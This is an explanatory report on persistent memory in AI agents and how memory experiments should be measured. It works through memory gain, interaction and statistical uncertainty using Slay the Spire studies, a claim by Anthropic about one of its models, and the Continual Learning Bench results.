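# Whether Persistent Memory Makes Frontier AI Models More Capable, and How Memory Tests Measure It

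## What persistent memory is and how its effect is measured

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent saves outside its model's weights and can read in a later session. An agent is a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that repeatedly calls a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model. The saved information can be as simple as a folder of text files. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a memory feature, and developers of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) now build agents that work on the same project for weeks. The question is whether an agent with notes from its past work achieves more than the same agent without them and, if so, how much of the improvement comes from the notes.

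### Why a model forgets

A language model keeps nothing between requests. It reads the text in its context window, the limited amount it can consider at once, and produces an answer without changing its weights. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) attributes all apparent remembering to engineering around the model. Even a chatbot can recall what a user typed five minutes ago only because software resends the earlier conversation with the new message.

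That software, called the harness, is everything around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and loop of action. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) defines a session as the transcript of messages and tool calls in which the agent works. When the session ends, an ordinary harness starts the next one with an empty transcript. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that most agents are designed to finish a task and then reset, which erases whatever they learned about which sources to trust or which approaches to abandon. A larger context window doesn't prevent this loss, since it only lets one session run longer.

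A memory system is the part of the harness that controls what is stored, how it is reorganised and what the model is shown later.

### Writing, reorganising and reading

The model may write notes itself by calling a tool while it works, or a separate program may extract what looks useful from the conversation. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of Mem0, a memory product whose harness sends every new turn of a conversation to a second model, which reduces it to standalone facts. The agent doesn't have to write the notes, but the original wording is lost. Either way, the choice of what to record comes before the next task is known. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) therefore describes each note as a prediction, possibly wrong, that something will matter later.

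Notes also become outdated, repeat each other and conflict, so most memory systems have some way to merge, correct and delete them. The agent can do this while it works, or a model can do it between sessions, a process Anthropic calls dreaming.

A good memory store can still fail when the agent reads from it. The agent may have to search for a note itself, or the harness may put certain notes into the context window at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, automatically loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, according to Rijo. The loading is limited because notes take up room in the same window they are supposed to relieve. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's work, lists four layers of storage that follow from this constraint: raw transcripts at the bottom, then selected notes,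 then linked pages organised by topic, and at the top a short text that every session receives without searching. The transcripts are worth keeping even if they are rarely read, because they can be used later to check whether a note was true.

### One cycle with a file-based tool

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a feature, announced in September 2025, that gives Claude a directory and six commands to view, create, edit, add to, delete and rename files. Claude has no direct access to the disk, so it requests each operation, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result as text.

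In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude first lists the directory, and the application returns the names and sizes of two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. Claude has not yet seen the contents of either file, so it must judge from the names which to open. It opens the guidelines, which include instructions to address customers by their first name and use empathetic language, and then follows them when helping with the reply.

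The printed example ends before Claude has written anything to memory. Suppose the user then objects that the draft promised a refund on a sale item, which needs a manager's approval. Claude can add that rule to the refund file. A week later, a different customer asks about a different sale item. The new session has an empty transcript, but the directory is still there, so Claude lists it, opens the refund file, finds the rule and asks for approval before promising a refund.

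Several things could go wrong in this example. Claude might record the rule incorrectly, or file it under a name too unclear to be useful a week later. It might open only the guidelines again, as it did the first time, or read the rule but not follow it. Any of these failures could produce a disappointing result in a memory experiment, and the final score alone isn't enough to identify which one occurred.

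When the memory tool is switched on, Anthropic's software also automatically adds instructions to the prompt. The agent is told to view the memory directory before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that it could be interrupted at any moment. An agent with the tool therefore differs from one without it in its instructions as well as its access to old notes.

The basic ideas are older than the products. In 2023, Reflexion had an agent write in plain language why an attempt had failed and read the explanation before trying again. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from the same year, saved working code as skills for later use. MemGPT, which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, also released in 2023, treated the context window like a computer's main memory and moved information between it and slower storage, as Rijo recounts.

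### What counts as memory

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) provides notation that helps distinguish persistent memory from related mechanisms such as training. A model's output X follows a probability distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and C is its context, the text available to it when it produces the output. Training changes θ, while a note changes only C, and only when the model reads it. If the directory of notes is deleted, the model behaves exactly as it did before it took any.

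In-context learning, in which a model improves by using earlier examples still in its context window, also works through C. For example, a model may handle an eleventh ticket better if ten solved tickets come before it in the context. Nothing has to be saved, and the benefit ends with the session.

Compaction is harder to distinguish from note-taking because it also produces a written summary. The summary replaces earlier parts of a long session so that a single task can continue in a fresh context window. The harness usually triggers compaction when the current window is nearly full. Anthropic suggests using it with the memory tool, since a file can preserve details that the summary leaves out.

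In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and copies the relevant passages into the context window. An agent that looks things up in a fixed company handbook uses this method, but the handbook does not record the agent's own experience. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes memory systems by how they manage information over its life cycle. A memory system has to select what to store, update it when needed, resolve conflicts and delete entries, which neither a search function nor a long context window does.

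Researchers define memory differently. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), memory means knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. This definition excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). By contrast, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calls a system stateful if it can use its history in any way, including through a transcript that grows from task to task. The benchmark compares such transcripts with dedicated memory systems and with programming agents that compact their conversations as they work. Kumar also accepts compaction as a way of forming memories. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses a still broader definition, which includes memory held in a model's parameters.

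The choice of definition changes what an experiment appears to show. Suppose an agent scores 50 when it starts every task fresh, 70 when it starts each task fresh but has notes, and 72 when it instead keeps one long transcript of all its work so far. On Anthropic's definition, memory has added 20 points. On the wider definition, the notes and the transcript are two ways of carrying experience forward, and the notes work slightly less well. Both readings are correct, but they answer different questions. In any memory experiment, the first score to look for is that of the agent that carried nothing over.

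### Memory gain and interaction

That agent is the stateless baseline: the same model and harness on the same tasks, with nothing carried over between them. A high score by itself is no evidence of a useful memory. As Lorica observes, an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, which is why he recommends a comparison with an identical agent whose memory someone wipes after each task. If S(m, memory) is the score of model m with persistent memory and S(m, no memory) is the score of its stateless baseline, the memory gain is

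G(m) = S(m, memory) − S(m, no memory).

Asawa and colleagues apply the same subtraction to each problem. They reason that a problem's difficulty affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes that effect and leaves the contribution of experience.

A second subtraction is necessary to find out whether memory does more for better models. The interaction is the difference between two models' memory gains:

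Interaction = G(strong model) − G(weak model).

This requires four scores. Here is an example with invented ones, each out of 100 tasks:

| | No memory | With memory | Memory gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak model | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong model | 60 | 85 | 25 |

Memory raises the weak model's score by 10 points and the strong model's by 25, so the interaction is 15 points. A company that replaced the weak model without memory with the strong model with memory could accurately announce an improvement of 55 points. Of these, 30 would have come from the better model without memory, 10 would have come from adding memory to the old model, and 15 appear only when the two changes are combined. The two scores in the announcement aren't enough to work out this breakdown. Testing both models only with memory wouldn't be enough either, because the resulting gap of 45 points mixes the strong model's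 general ability with its skill at using notes.

The interaction also has a weakness near the top of the scale. Suppose memory took the weak model from 30 to 50 and the strong one from 85 to 95. The interaction would be −10, which would suggest that the weak model benefits more. But the strong model had only 15 points left to gain. This distance between a baseline score and the highest possible score is called the headroom. The strong model gained two thirds of its headroom, while the weak one gained less than a third. For this reason, some benchmarks divide the gain by the headroom. Neither measure is obviously right. If they give different answers about which model benefits more, the safest conclusion is that the test was too easy for the strong model.

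Chance affects differences between scores more than the scores themselves, because each subtraction combines the scores' errors. If the tasks in the table are independent and each is either solved or not, the strong model's gain of 25 points has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 6 points, so the gain is very probably real. The weak model's gain of 10 points has a standard error of nearly 7 and could easily be luck. The interaction, the 15-point difference between the two gains, has a standard error of about 9, which is too large to rule out that memory helps both models equally. Running both conditions on the same tasks can reduce these errors. But memory also increases them by making later tasks depend on earlier ones, so one bad note saved after the third task can hurt performance on the next 97. Measuring this effect requires repeating the whole sequence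 several times.

### Learning or looking things up

None of the four scores shows what kind of improvement memory has produced. If the customer service agent handles 25 more tickets correctly thanks to its notes, its score rises by 25 points however the notes helped. The same tickets may have come up twice, and the agent only looked up the corrected replies it had saved. Or it may have saved the rule about sale items and applied it to customers and products it had never seen, in which case it learned something more general from its experience.

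To distinguish a stored rule from stored answers, experimenters can set later tasks that share a hidden rule with earlier ones but have different answers, so that only a stored rule helps. They can also change the rule halfway through to see whether the agent revises its notes or keeps relying on them. Reading the notes also helps, though finding a good rule there doesn't prove that the agent used it.

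Some researchers would not call this learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* argues that stored notes are an engineering substitute for durable learning, which takes place in the weights, and that nobody should evaluate them as if they were the real thing. Asawa and colleagues count any improvement that results from the system's earlier experience, whatever the mechanism. Their standard seems more useful for judging what agents can achieve, because a rule that works on new cases is valuable whether it is stored in a file or in the weights. The objection still applies to the broader claim that memory makes a model more capable in general. An agent with excellent notes on one company's refunds loses its advantage at a company where those notes don't apply.

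### What else changes when memory is added

Experimenters who give an agent memory nearly always change other things at the same time. The agent may use more tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and so do more thinking about each task. It may get extra attempts, or feedback on its answers that the baseline never receives. The prompt may contain new wording, such as advice to check assumptions or plan ahead, that would have helped without any notes. The agent may also use a file tool for working notes within a single task. A separate model that tidies the notes may contribute to the result, as may hints from the person who set up the directory. Memory also looks better than it is if the baseline has poor elicitation, the prompting, tools and other help meant to bring out a model's best performance. Experimenters can remove many of these differences by leaving the memory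 tool and its instructions in place for the baseline, emptying the directory before every task, and setting equal limits on tokens and attempts.

To find out which change mattered, researchers use ablation, which means removing one component and keeping everything else fixed. Rijo reports an example from Anthropic's internal test of agents carrying out searches. Combining the company's memory tool with a feature that clears old tool results out of the context window raised performance by 39% over the baseline, while clearing alone raised it by 29%. If the baseline had scored 100, the memory tool would have added 10 points to the 29 from clearing. Someone who saw only the combined result might have credited memory with all 39 points. These two results don't include the memory tool without clearing. Both features relieve a crowded context window, so memory might well have added more than 10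 points for an agent without clearing.

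## Memory gains in Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower floor by floor, fighting monsters. Each turn, the player draws five cards, gets three units of energy to play them, and decides how much to use for attacking and how much for blocking the enemy's next attack. Between fights, the player picks a route on a branching map, adds cards to the deck and buys items. A standard game has three acts, each ending with a boss, and a player who runs out of health starts again from the first floor. The sequel, Slay the Spire 2, came out in March 2026, according to ndwang's *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026).

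Early choices in the game affect later fights. A card that wins the first few fights may be useless against a boss 30 floors later, and health lost to a minor enemy is still missing in the next fight. A test of *sts-rl-agent*, a small neural network for the first game, measured how much the choices between fights matter. The same search program played every fight, while either a simple bot or the network made all the other decisions. Over 50 random setups, the bot won three games (6%) and the network won seven (14%), which is too few wins to conclude much. But the network also raised the average floor reached from 31.2 to 42.5, which is a large difference.

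*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a median of 67 strategic decisions per game of the sequel, plus roughly 500 smaller ones that simple rules or a cheaper model could handle. Because the cards, maps and rewards are random, an agent can't save a winning series of moves and repeat it, but it can save facts that recur, such as how a particular boss attacks, and advice about which cards work well together. People win only 16% of games at the lowest difficulty, according to the game's developer.

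### Anthropic's claim about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and compared it on Slay the Spire with Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model it offered to the public. According to the launch announcement, persistent file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance "three times more than for Opus 4.8". Fable 5 also reached the final act three times more often.

The first of these is a claim about the interaction between model and memory, expressed as a ratio of two memory gains:

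G(Fable 5) / G(Opus 4.8) = 3.

To check it, a reader would need each model's score with and without memory, the performance measure, the number of games and the prompts. None of these is in the announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long technical report released with the model, has a capabilities chapter covering more than 40 benchmarks, but the chapter includes neither Slay the Spire nor any other comparison with and without persistent memory. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, has sections on coding, cybersecurity and science but none on memory.

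In the same chapter, Anthropic gives two models' scores with and without programming tools on BenchCAD, a test in which models write code for three-dimensional parts after seeing pictures of them. Tools raised the score of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, from 0.379 to 0.650, and that of the older Mythos Preview from 0.356 to 0.610. The gains were 0.271 and 0.254, so tools helped both models about equally. Anthropic did not publish the equivalent four scores for Slay the Spire, which readers would need to judge the claim about memory in the same way.

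It is also unclear whether the memory files carried lessons from one game to the next. One game is long enough to fill a context window, so the agent may have used the files mostly to keep track of the game it was playing. Anthropic also does not specify whether the directory started empty, or whether the agents without memory had the same instructions and number of attempts.

The claim about the final act is even harder to interpret. If both models had memory, the comparison mixes Fable 5's greater skill at the game with whatever it gained from its notes. "Final act" is also ambiguous, because the first game has a hidden fourth act after the usual three.

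### Three ways to compare two gains

In a hypothetical example, memory raises a weak model's score from 10 to 12 out of 100 and a strong model's from 20 to 26.

| | No memory | With memory | Gain in points | Gain in percent | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak model | 10 | 12 | 2 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Strong model | 20 | 26 | 6 | 30% | 7.5% |
| Strong gain ÷ weak gain | | | 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

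The strong model gains three times as many points as the weak one, but only 1.5 times as much as a percentage of its starting score, because it started higher. If "three times more" referred to percentages, the strong model would have to improve by 60%, from 20 to 32, a gain of 12 points and six times the weak model's. A strict reader might take "three times more" to mean four times as much, although most people don't use the phrase that way.

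A ratio is also very sensitive to chance when its denominator is small. If the weak model happened to score one point lower with memory, its gain would fall from 2 to 1 and the ratio would rise to 6. If it happened to score one point higher, the ratio would fall to 2. If memory made no difference to the weak model, the ratio would be undefined. Reporting the difference between the gains, or a table of the four scores, avoids these problems.

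A stronger model may gain more from memory in this game because it gets further and has more to write down, which might explain Fable 5's advantage. An agent that usually dies in the first act can write notes only about that act, while one that often reaches the third can also describe enemies that the weaker agent never meets. Anthropic could test this explanation by giving each model the other's notes. If Opus 4.8 did just as well as Fable 5 when both used Fable 5's notes, the difference would come from what the models wrote rather than how they used it.

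### A new prompt for every decision

*AgenticSTS*, which a team at Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions published in July 2026, has far more detail. It is an agent for Slay the Spire 2 as well as a collection of its games. The agent never sees a transcript of its earlier decisions. For each new decision, the harness writes a fresh message from five layers of information:

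| Layer | Contents | Can the agent's experience change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role and general instructions | No |
| 2 | The current situation and the legal moves | No |
| 3 | Rules of the game, such as what each card does | No |
| 4 | Summaries of earlier games | Yes, after a game |
| 5 | Strategic skills, each with a condition that triggers it | Yes, after a game |

Cheng and colleagues write this as

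u_d = π(L₁, L₂(s_d), L₃(s_d), L₄(s_d), L₅(s_d)),

where s_d is the state of the game at decision d, the L's are the layers, and π is the procedure that puts the selected pieces together into the message u_d. Only the fourth and fifth layers can hold persistent memory. The third is closer to a handbook.

One of the published prompts comes from floor 43, where the agent meets an enemy named Soul Nexus. The second layer lists the enemy's 234 points of health, its upcoming attack for 21 damage, and the seven cards in the agent's hand. The third includes the rule that unspent energy is lost. The fourth contains a warning from earlier games that the enemy starts dealing about 40 damage at a time if the fight goes past the third round, so a quick win is best. The fifth gives general advice for such fights, such as using up potions instead of dying with them. The model replied with a plan for the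 whole turn, which was to use a potion that drains the enemy's health every round and then play five cards in a particular order.

The agent does carry some information from one decision to the next. Within a game, it passes itself a short plan for its deck, and during a fight it can see a few recent messages, but both have fixed limits. If every decision added s tokens to a transcript, the prompt for decision d would contain about d × s tokens, and the total over a game would grow with the square of the number of decisions. In *AgenticSTS*, the layers can never take up more than the sum of kᵢ × sᵢ, where kᵢ is the largest number of items allowed from layer i and sᵢ is the largest size of each item. The median message for a strategic decision has about 5,000 tokens, not counting the constant instructions that precede it. Cheng and colleagues also tested another agent that kept a transcript,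 and its prompts grew from about 9,000 tokens to as many as 500,000 in one game.

The main benefit of this design for measuring memory is that experimenters can switch off one layer without changing the others. This is difficult with a transcript, which mixes old observations, mistakes, plans and lessons in the same text.

### Adding and removing layers

The team released records of 298 completed games. The main experiment consists of 50 of them, ten in each of five conditions, all played with the same character at the lowest difficulty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the strategic decisions. A loss scored one point for each floor reached plus about 17 for each boss beaten, and a win scored 100.

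| Condition | Wins | Mean score | Mean floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline: reduced prompt, no skills or summaries | 3/10 | 70.4 | 39.2 |
| Full prompt, no skills or summaries | 4/10 | 69.6 | 38.4 |
| Full prompt and skills written by people | 6/10 | 85.5 | 43.9 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6/10 | 83.3 | 43.4 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people, and summaries | 6/10 | 82.1 | 42.2 |

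The rise from three wins to six attracted attention. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* covered it under the heading "A skill library doubles the win rate", but added that ten games per condition might be too few to rule out noise. The size of the gain also depends on the measure, since wins doubled between the baseline and the first condition with skills, while the mean score rose by 21% and the mean floor by 12%.

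The second condition is a better control for the skills than the baseline. Both leave out the skills, but the baseline's harness also lacks a running plan for the deck and recent messages during fights, and its prompt has fewer hints. Skills added two wins in ten games compared with the second condition, and three compared with the baseline.

Adding summaries of earlier games to the skills produced no further wins, and the mean score fell slightly. The summaries may still be useful on their own, since Cheng and colleagues tested them only in combination with skills. If the two layers contain much of the same advice, whichever is added second will look useless. Testing summaries without skills would help to settle this.

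A more serious limitation is where the skills came from. People wrote the skills used in the third and fifth conditions. In the fourth, a procedure filled in five templates that the team had designed for fights, bosses, deck-building, the map and the stops between fights. The team froze the stored information in all five conditions, so nothing the agent learned in its first game could help it in its tenth. This makes the games independent of each other, which simplifies the statistics, but it also means the experiment tests only reading from memory, not writing to it. The results therefore measure the value of good advice in the prompt more than the value of an agent's own experience.

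### Three wins against six

Even the value of the advice is uncertain with so few games. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for comparisons of this size, starts by assuming that the skills made no difference. The nine wins in the 20 games would then have happened anyway, and only chance would have decided how many fell in each group of ten.

There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 games are wins. To count the choices with exactly three wins in the baseline group and six in the group with skills, multiply the 120 ways to pick three games out of ten by the 210 ways to pick six out of ten. This gives 25,200, or 15% of the total. Results even more favourable to the skills are also possible:

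| Baseline wins | Wins with skills | Number of ways |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 6 | 25,200 |
| 2 | 7 | 5,400 |
| 1 | 8 | 450 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| | Total | 31,060 |

These add up to 18.5% of all the ways. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the opposite direction, since harm from the skills would have been just as notable. That doubles the figure to 37%, or p ≈ 0.37. If the skills did nothing, a gap at least this large would still turn up in more than a third of such experiments. For the better control, with four wins against six, p is about 0.66.

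Cheng and colleagues report the first of these p-values and call the result directional, not statistically decisive. They also combine all three conditions with skills (18 wins in 30 games) and compare them with the two without skills (7 in 20), which gives p ≈ 0.148. This comparison has a larger sample, but it again includes the reduced baseline, so part of the difference may come from the prompt.

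The skills may still work. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate is 11% to 60% for the baseline and 31% to 83% with skills, which is compatible with either no effect or a very large one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment would need roughly 40 to 50 games per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If they were 40% and 60%, it would need about 100. Ten games per condition is normal in this field, though. Cheng and colleagues cite a typical range of 3 to 25 in recent tests of agents on other games. Larger samples would also take time to collect, since the median game of Slay the Spire 2 lasts about 80 minutes.

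The same arithmetic shows why the number of games matters for Anthropic's claim. Suppose Opus 4.8 reached the final act in 1 of 10 games and Fable 5 in 3 of 10. Fable 5 would have reached it three times as often, but Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.58. If they had instead reached it in 10 and 30 of 100 games, the ratio would be the same, but p would be below 0.001.

### The same memory in three models

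Cheng and colleagues say the stored skills and summaries were derived from Gemini's games. They also gave this information, unchanged, to two other models, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each played five games with it and five without. The Gemini results come from the main experiment.

| Model | Score without | Score with | Gain in points | Gain in percent | Wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
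| Qwen 3.6 27B | 14.6 | 26.9 | +12.3 | +84.5% | 0/5 → 0/5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 33.8 | −7.5 | −18.1% | 0/5 → 0/5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 82.1 | +11.7 | +16.6% | 3/10 → 6/10 |

Gemini is by far the strongest player of the three models, and Qwen is the weakest. With memory, the two gained almost the same number of points. Qwen gained five times as much as Gemini in percentage terms, but Gemini gained nearly three times as much as Qwen as a share of headroom, and only Gemini gained any wins. A company could truthfully report any one of these comparisons, so the ambiguity in "three times more" is a practical problem that can reverse the answer about which model benefits more.

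With five games in each group, the results for Qwen and DeepSeek could both be luck. The 95% interval for Qwen's score with memory is 13.8 to 41.9, which includes its score without memory. DeepSeek's interval also includes its score without memory. The Decoder concludes that memory contents seem tied to the model that created them. That may be right, but the evidence is thin because one of the two borrowing models scored higher and the other lower, and people had written some of the skills.

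### When the agent writes its own notes

Another part of *AgenticSTS* is closer to how agents use persistent memory in practice. After each game, one model summarises what happened, and another looks for fights in which the agent lost more health than usual against that enemy and proposes a new skill. The harness tests the proposal on three resampled decisions, and it must help in at least two and do no harm in any. Further checks compare it with existing skills, and most proposals are rejected or merged with an older skill.

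One surviving skill is for fighting a boss that removes certain types of card from play on turns 2, 5, 8 and 11. The agent noted that it should hold back its most important cards on those turns and play other types instead. This rule applies to any deck, so it is more useful than a single saved move, which would help little the next time the agent meets this boss with a different deck.

To test how far this learning could take the agent, the team had it move up one difficulty level after each win and retry the same level after each loss. The game has 11 levels, from 0 to 10. Agents that updated their memory after games reached levels 6 to 8, while those that didn't reached levels 2 to 4.

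This looks like a bigger effect than the one in the main experiment, but the measure is weak. It is the highest level an agent attempted, and the number of games differed between the sequences. Playing more games raises the final level even without memory. An agent that learns nothing and wins 30% of its games at every level would reach level 6, which takes six wins, after about 20 games on average. A fair comparison would give every agent the same number of games and repeat each sequence several times.

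### Why zero wins is the wrong baseline

AGI-Eval, a public benchmark, lists no wins for five frontier model configurations at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2. The best run ended on floor 33. *AgenticSTS* reports six wins in ten, but memory may not account for the whole difference.

But the agent in *AgenticSTS* already won three games in ten with no skills or summaries, so memory can't explain those wins. AGI-Eval's agents had different interfaces, prompts, token limits and model settings, and the number of games varied from one model to the next. Any of these could account for the gap between AGI-Eval's zero wins and those three. Using the zero as a baseline would make a gain of 20 or 30 percentage points look like 60. Cheng and colleagues use AGI-Eval only as a sign that the game is hard. They treat the human win rate of 16%, which covers 240 million games by players of all skill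 levels, in the same way.

*AgenticSTS* makes a closer comparison between its own agent and two publicly available ones, STS2MCP and CharTyr, which both keep a growing transcript. All three agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategic decisions and played the same character at the same difficulty. The two competitors lost all five of their games, with mean final floors of 17.6 and 5.6, and used 66 to 90 times as many new tokens per point scored as the *AgenticSTS* agent.

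The wins alone aren't much evidence, since an agent that wins 30% of its games will lose five in a row about one time in six. The difference in floors is harder to attribute to luck, but it has several possible causes. CharTyr often attempted invalid moves and died early as a result. Both competitors called the model once for every action, while *AgenticSTS* could plan a whole turn in one call. The competitors also ran on a slightly later version of the game and used the model's default amount of thinking.

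Since *AgenticSTS* did far better than both even without its skills and summaries, persistent memory can't be the main reason for the gap, but the short, organised prompt might be. Testing that would require running a growing transcript inside the *AgenticSTS* harness with the same model, game version and scoring. Cheng and colleagues built the release so that other researchers can add this condition, but they haven't run it.

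## Tests built from sequences of related tasks

Testing whether agents learn from their own experience, which the main *AgenticSTS* experiment didn't do, requires a sequence of tasks in which the early ones reveal something that the later ones need. Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), released in June 2026, consists of six such sequences totaling 301 problems. Asawa and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the data company Snorkel AI designed all six from scratch.

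Benchmark writers deliberately make their questions independent of each other, so CL-Bench couldn't be built by stringing existing questions together. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving the first problem is little help with the second. The problems in a CL-Bench sequence share a hidden structure. General training shouldn't reveal this structure, so even a very capable model starts with a low score, but the environment provides enough evidence for an agent to work it out. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that knowledge from early problems would be useful later.

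| Task | Problems | Hidden structure | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug reports from two Python projects | Where the code and tests are, and how the maintainers write fixes | Fixing each bug in few steps |
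| Cohort studies | 20 datasets about a fictional disease | Which traits predict survival across five studies with different biases | Accurate survival estimates for 36 groups |
| Database exploration | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | Correct answers after few queries |
| Exploitable poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three types of opponent | Profit |
| Sales prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates of different products and stores | Accurate forecasts |

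Conditions also change partway through each sequence. For example, the poker opponent switches strategy, and the bug reports move from one project to the other. An agent therefore has to notice when its experience no longer applies.

### Forty questions about one database

In database exploration, which Anthropic later used to compare successive Claude models, the agent answers questions about Amazon products in three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. It gets no description of the ten tables. Asawa and colleagues shortened the column names and added traps. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two categories, and some columns are decoys with outdated or missing values. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, before it answers. If it uses q queries, its reward is

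r = 1 − q/15

for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

In a printed example, the eighth question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers the right table (g2_reviews) and column (vrf) needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that starts from scratch needs two or three queries to find the table and column again, and scores 0.87 or 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes. The agent learns that there has been a migration but has to work out which of its old facts still hold. Some changes are easy to notice, such as a renamed table that makes an old query fail. Others are more dangerous because they produce no error message. For example, Electronics gets a second price column with updated prices while the old column remains, so a remembered query still runs but returns an outdated price.

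Experience helped mainly by turning failures into correct answers, rather than by saving a query or two as in the example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.38 per question when it kept its full history and 0.16 when it started each question afresh, because without the history it often scored zero.

### Reward, gain and the reference ceiling

CL-Bench has two main measures, reward and gain. Reward is how well the agent does with its experience. Gain is the memory gain defined earlier, which is the reward with experience (r_with) minus the stateless baseline's reward (r_without).

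In a hypothetical example, two agents answer the same database questions:

| | Average reward, stateless | Average reward with experience | Gain | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Agent B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 40% |

Agent A has the higher reward, so a company that needs answers today should choose it. Agent B learned four times as much from its experience but started with a much lower reward.

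Rewards can't be averaged across the six tasks directly, because poker profits and forecast errors have different units. Asawa and colleagues therefore set a reference ceiling for each task, r_max, and divide the gain by the headroom below it:

normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without).

This is the last column of the table. Normalised reward has the same form, but every system is measured from the same starting point, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory:

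normalised reward = (r_with − r_reference) / (r_max − r_reference).

If GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 in the example, Agent A's normalised reward would be 36% and Agent B's 4%. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), which tests a later learning method, reports only normalised reward for its agents, so those scores combine what the agents learned with what they could already do.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six tasks, so a sequence of 12 forecasts counts as much as one of 120 poker hands. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, the normalised gains calculated from the published totals are 71% in sales prediction, 25% in database exploration, 24% in spectrum monitoring, 23% in codebase adaptation, 7% in cohort studies and 3% in poker. Sales prediction accounts for nearly half of the average. In that task the agent sees only one store's sales for the past year, and the company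 deletes older records. An agent with memory can keep those records, so part of its gain may come from having more data rather than a better understanding of the business.

In the real results, too, the highest reward and the highest gain belong to different systems. In codebase adaptation, a memory system called ACE had the highest total reward, 11.6, and a gain of 1.6. Mem0 had a total reward of 11.1 but the highest gain, 3.0. The order reverses because ACE's stateless baseline was 10.0 and Mem0's was 8.1, even though both used GPT-5.4.

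### Full history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system. The simplest approach, in-context learning, leaves the whole history in the context window until it no longer fits. Anthropic's narrower definition doesn't count this as memory, so it is a useful comparison for systems that do qualify. In the notepad approach, the model keeps rewriting a set of notes that it is shown at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, each keep one long conversation and compact it when necessary.

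All systems ran five times except Codex, which mostly ran once. By late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues had revised some figures on the public leaderboard, but it still listed the same 12 systems and no newer models.

| System and model | Reward, June (%) | Gain, June (%) | Reward, Nov. (%) | Gain, Nov. (%) | Cost per full run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 24.1 | $30 |
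| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 15.5 | $8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 5.7 | 12.0 | $27 |
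| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 8.1 | $13 |
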